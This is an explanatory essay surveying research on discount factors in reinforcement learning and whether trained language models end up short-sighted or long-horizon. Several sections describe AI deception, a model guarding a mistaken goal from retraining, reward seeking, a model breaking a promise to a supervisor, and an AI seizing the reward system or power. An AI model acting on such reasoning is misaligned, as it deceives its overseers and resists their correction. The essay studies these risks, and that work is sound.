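With γ = 1, the incentives in training resemble a hard cutoff at the end of the attempt. As designers train models on longer tasks, the cutoff moves further away.

Some designers do discount by turn, as Chen and colleagues did with γ = 0.95. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested turn-level discounting in *ProCredit*, using agents that do errands in simulated apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and disabling the others. They rewarded each turn according to how many of the task's acceptance checks it newly satisfied. Undiscounted returns worked better at all three model sizes. Discounting made attempts shorter, and the agents failed hard tasks as a result.

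With the largest model, an older method that used the same progress rewards and its default γ of 0.95 completed 57% of the standard test tasks, compared with 75% for GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the discount. In a 40-turn attempt, a γ of 0.95 leaves the first turn with only 14% of the credit for the final outcome.

Designers sometimes want shorter attempts. In *GEM* (2025), a language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learned whether the number was higher or lower. Models trained with a lower γ took fewer turns, approaching the average of about 5.6 that repeated halving needs. Standard GRPO does not allow γ to be lowered, so its users have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns. Discounting often helps GRPO on tasks outside language. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) applied GRPO to classic control problems and found that 0.99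 was often the best γ.

These experiments show how γ affects the length and quality of what a model learns to do within an attempt. They provide little evidence about how the trained model would compare a reward today with one next month, because no reward in training took a month to arrive.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems with Myopia*, distinguish myopic training, which rewards an agent only for near-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the agent's reasoning never sacrifices anything now for something later. They warn that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, so an agent trained only on short-term reward may still care about the long term.

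Xu and Hubinger's test case is a button that gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode presses it, while one that weights the next episode by γ presses it only if γ is below 0.1. Not pressing it is a simple model of deception, in which an AI hides its real goals, giving up reward now to gain more later. They therefore want agents that reliably press the button.

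Even an agent that cares only about its own episode might refrain if it believes that its counterparts in other episodes reason exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and its total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and its total is 0. Refraining looks better by 9 points, although the agent's choice has no effect on what its predecessor did.

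Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Suppose that pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at will not press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has passed. An agent may also have learned the wrong goal. If its goal is to leave the button alone, it will do so in every episode, however myopic it is.

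Training discourages some of this reasoning. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post that collects arguments about how AI systems could acquire longer-term goals, notes that a myopic training process selects against deals that lower an agent's short-term reward. In the button case, the agent loses a point every time it refrains. But this selection ends when training does, so a finished model could start to reason this way, and no further update would correct it.

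### Cooperation at γ = 0

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms with γ = 0 really produce short-sighted behavior. Their agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
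|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 now and loses 1 at the next step. An ideal maximizer therefore cooperates only if γ is above 0.5, and at γ = 0 it should always defect.

A plain policy-gradient learner did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. With this addition, many of the agents cooperated, even though each still learned with γ = 0. An agent that had cooperated at the previous step started from a better position and scored higher, so the selection process copied it. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

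Q-learning also failed to stay short-sighted in some runs, even without any such selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In another five runs from the same paper, two agents learned to cooperate. This happened because Q-learning averages past rewards. The agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly defects right after defecting, which brings −0.5, and cooperates right after cooperating, which brings 0. The two actions can then look about equally good, even though defecting is always better at the present step.

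Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level of the plain learner, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. The method did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training improved predictions of what users would click but also made users' interests change faster and further.

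These environments are tiny, and the agent in the policy-gradient test had a single parameter. The tests prove that setting γ = 0 in the code does not guarantee short-sighted behavior, but they do not show how often larger systems will behave far-sightedly despite that setting.

### What counts as an episode

An agent's incentives depend on which consequences its updates respond to, and designers can misjudge which ones those are. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training ran from January 1 to July 1, this period cannot be longer than six months, because no update could have responded to anything after July 1. The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural unit the designers have in mind, such as a game of chess or a conversation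 with a user.

The episode a designer has in mind often matches the one training incentivizes, but not always. In the standard design, a language model's computation at one token also feeds into its predictions of later tokens, and training rewards it for making that computation useful to them. A designer who treats each token's prediction as a separate episode could therefore wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to think ahead. Population-based training likewise extended the incentivized episode beyond the single step one would expect from γ = 0.

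Even when designers identify the incentivized episode correctly, a model can learn goals that reach beyond it. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could instead learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. If no situation in training lets it give up coins now to get more after the ten minutes, both goals can earn the same reward. In a loose parallel from human evolution, some people care about consequences a trillion years away, although natural selection has never responded to them.

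An agent's weighing of delays can be corrected only in the trade-offs that training includes. If those all span less than ten minutes, a low discount factor γ can make the agent impatient within that range without determining how it weighs rewards a year away.

*Non-myopia stories* suggests reasons why training might produce the longer-term goal, using the example of an AI rewarded each day for the stamps it collects that day. A goal of collecting stamps indefinitely is simpler than one that stops at midnight, and training may favor simple goals. The second reason applies if the AI has mistakenly learned to want only blue stamps. If it cares about the future, it may collect every color for now, so that training does not change its goal before it can pursue blue stamps freely. It would then earn more reward than if it cared only about today and ignored the other colors, so training could reinforce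 its concern for the future.

One commenter objected that this training would produce habits that had led to stamps in the past, without a goal of maximizing stamps. Another replied that an agent able to plan would do better than one that relied on habits, so training would favor planning. Krueger and colleagues' experiments support the idea that selection among many learners can lengthen an agent's horizon, but the stories about stamps and gold coins are supported only by argument.

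### Reward on the episode and return on the action

If a model learns to care about reward itself, how far ahead it looks depends on which quantity it values. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an AI that seeks high reward on the current episode from one that seeks a high return on its current action. That return determines how strongly training reinforces the action.

If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two quantities are equal at every step, so both AIs behave the same way and training does not favor either. The quantities differ when γ is below 1. Suppose a model can finish now with a 50% chance of success or work for another 100 steps and certainly succeed. An AI that seeks reward on the episode has not taken on γ as its own preference, so it will keep working. One that seeks return on its action has, and at γ = 0.99 it will finish now, because success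 in 100 steps is worth only 0.37 to it, compared with an expected 0.5 for finishing now.

MONA widens the difference by adding an overseer's approval to each action separately. Redwood Research thinks an AI that cares only about its current action could be safer, because taking over the world in a single action is nearly impossible. But Redwood finds this only somewhat reassuring, because the AI could still coordinate across actions. If it gained control of the reward system during one action, it could easily reward the others.

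The behavior of an AI that seeks reward on the episode depends heavily on how long it believes the episode is. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match one transcript. If a model gets a separate reward for checking its own work, the check is a separate episode. If the AI regards its whole deployment as one long episode, seizing power becomes a more plausible way to get high reward. If nobody is assigning rewards in deployment, the AI might act as though it were still in training, or its other motives might take over.

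Short-term goals may also change during deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, May 2026) argues that many fitness-seeking AIs would not care what happens years from now, but that one copy might adopt an ambitious aim while working on an unusually demanding task and then pass it to others through shared memory. An AI that wants to maximize current reward has little reason to preserve that goal, whereas an AI with a long-term goal has a reason to spread it.

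Mallen presents this as speculation. The post's example of a trait spreading this way is a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. That case suggests odd traits can spread between copies of a model, but it is not evidence that the copies' time horizons lengthen.

### What current models pursue

The best evidence on whether training teaches models to seek reward comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader, the system that scores its work, and measured how much the model's behavior changed to match.

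Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one set, graders rewarded a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then compared how often each copy used the style. A large difference in the grader's favor means that the model follows its grader's preference over the other authority's.

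They applied the method to successive versions of a model from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The difference in the grader's favor tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the differences between other authorities stayed small. The later version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or completing the task by any means.

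Højmark and colleagues tested the method on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading. On one coding style, the difference in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the trained one.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward. The experiments don't measure a discount rate, because they varied what the grader wanted and not when the reward would arrive. They also don't establish the model's time horizon, because the study's definition of a reward-seeker covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. A model that cares only about the current task could therefore produce the same results as one with plans for the next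 decade.

### How to measure a model's discount rate

To measure a discount rate, an experimenter would have to find the break-even ratio at several delays. Suppose an agent will give up a reward of 1 now only for a reward of at least 3 that arrives 100 steps later. If it discounts exponentially, its γ is 3^(−1/100), or about 0.989. A second test at 200 steps would show whether it does, because an exponential discounter would require 9, while a hyperbolic one with κ = 0.02 would require only 5. An agent with a hard cutoff between the two dates would refuse any offer at 200 steps.

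Doubt about the later reward can look like impatience. An agent that thinks there is only a 50% chance that the experimenter will deliver it will demand twice as much at every delay. A break-even ratio of 3 at 100 steps would then imply a γ of 0.996 rather than 0.989. Poor foresight can also look like impatience, as it did for the patient agents with noisy forecasts.

Asking a language model whether it would prefer $100 today or $110 next month avoids some of the practical difficulty, but the answer is hard to interpret. The model was trained on much human writing about such choices and may reproduce it. The answer also has no consequences for the model and may not match how it would trade off rewards during a long task.

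Redwood Research proposes "honest tests," in which developers would truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training in an isolated container, where it could set its reward to the maximum. Accepting would reveal a problem and might stop the developers from deploying the AI. An AI that cares only about reward on the current episode should accept, while one that wants influence in deployment should decline and keep behaving well.

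A test like this could distinguish an AI that cares only about the present episode from one willing to wait, but it would not give a value for γ. An AI might also decline the offer because it suspects that the developers will interrupt it and train the behavior away. Developers could try to earn its trust by keeping their promises. If they instead trained the AI to decline, it might learn only to disbelieve the offer, in which case later tests would not measure its patience.
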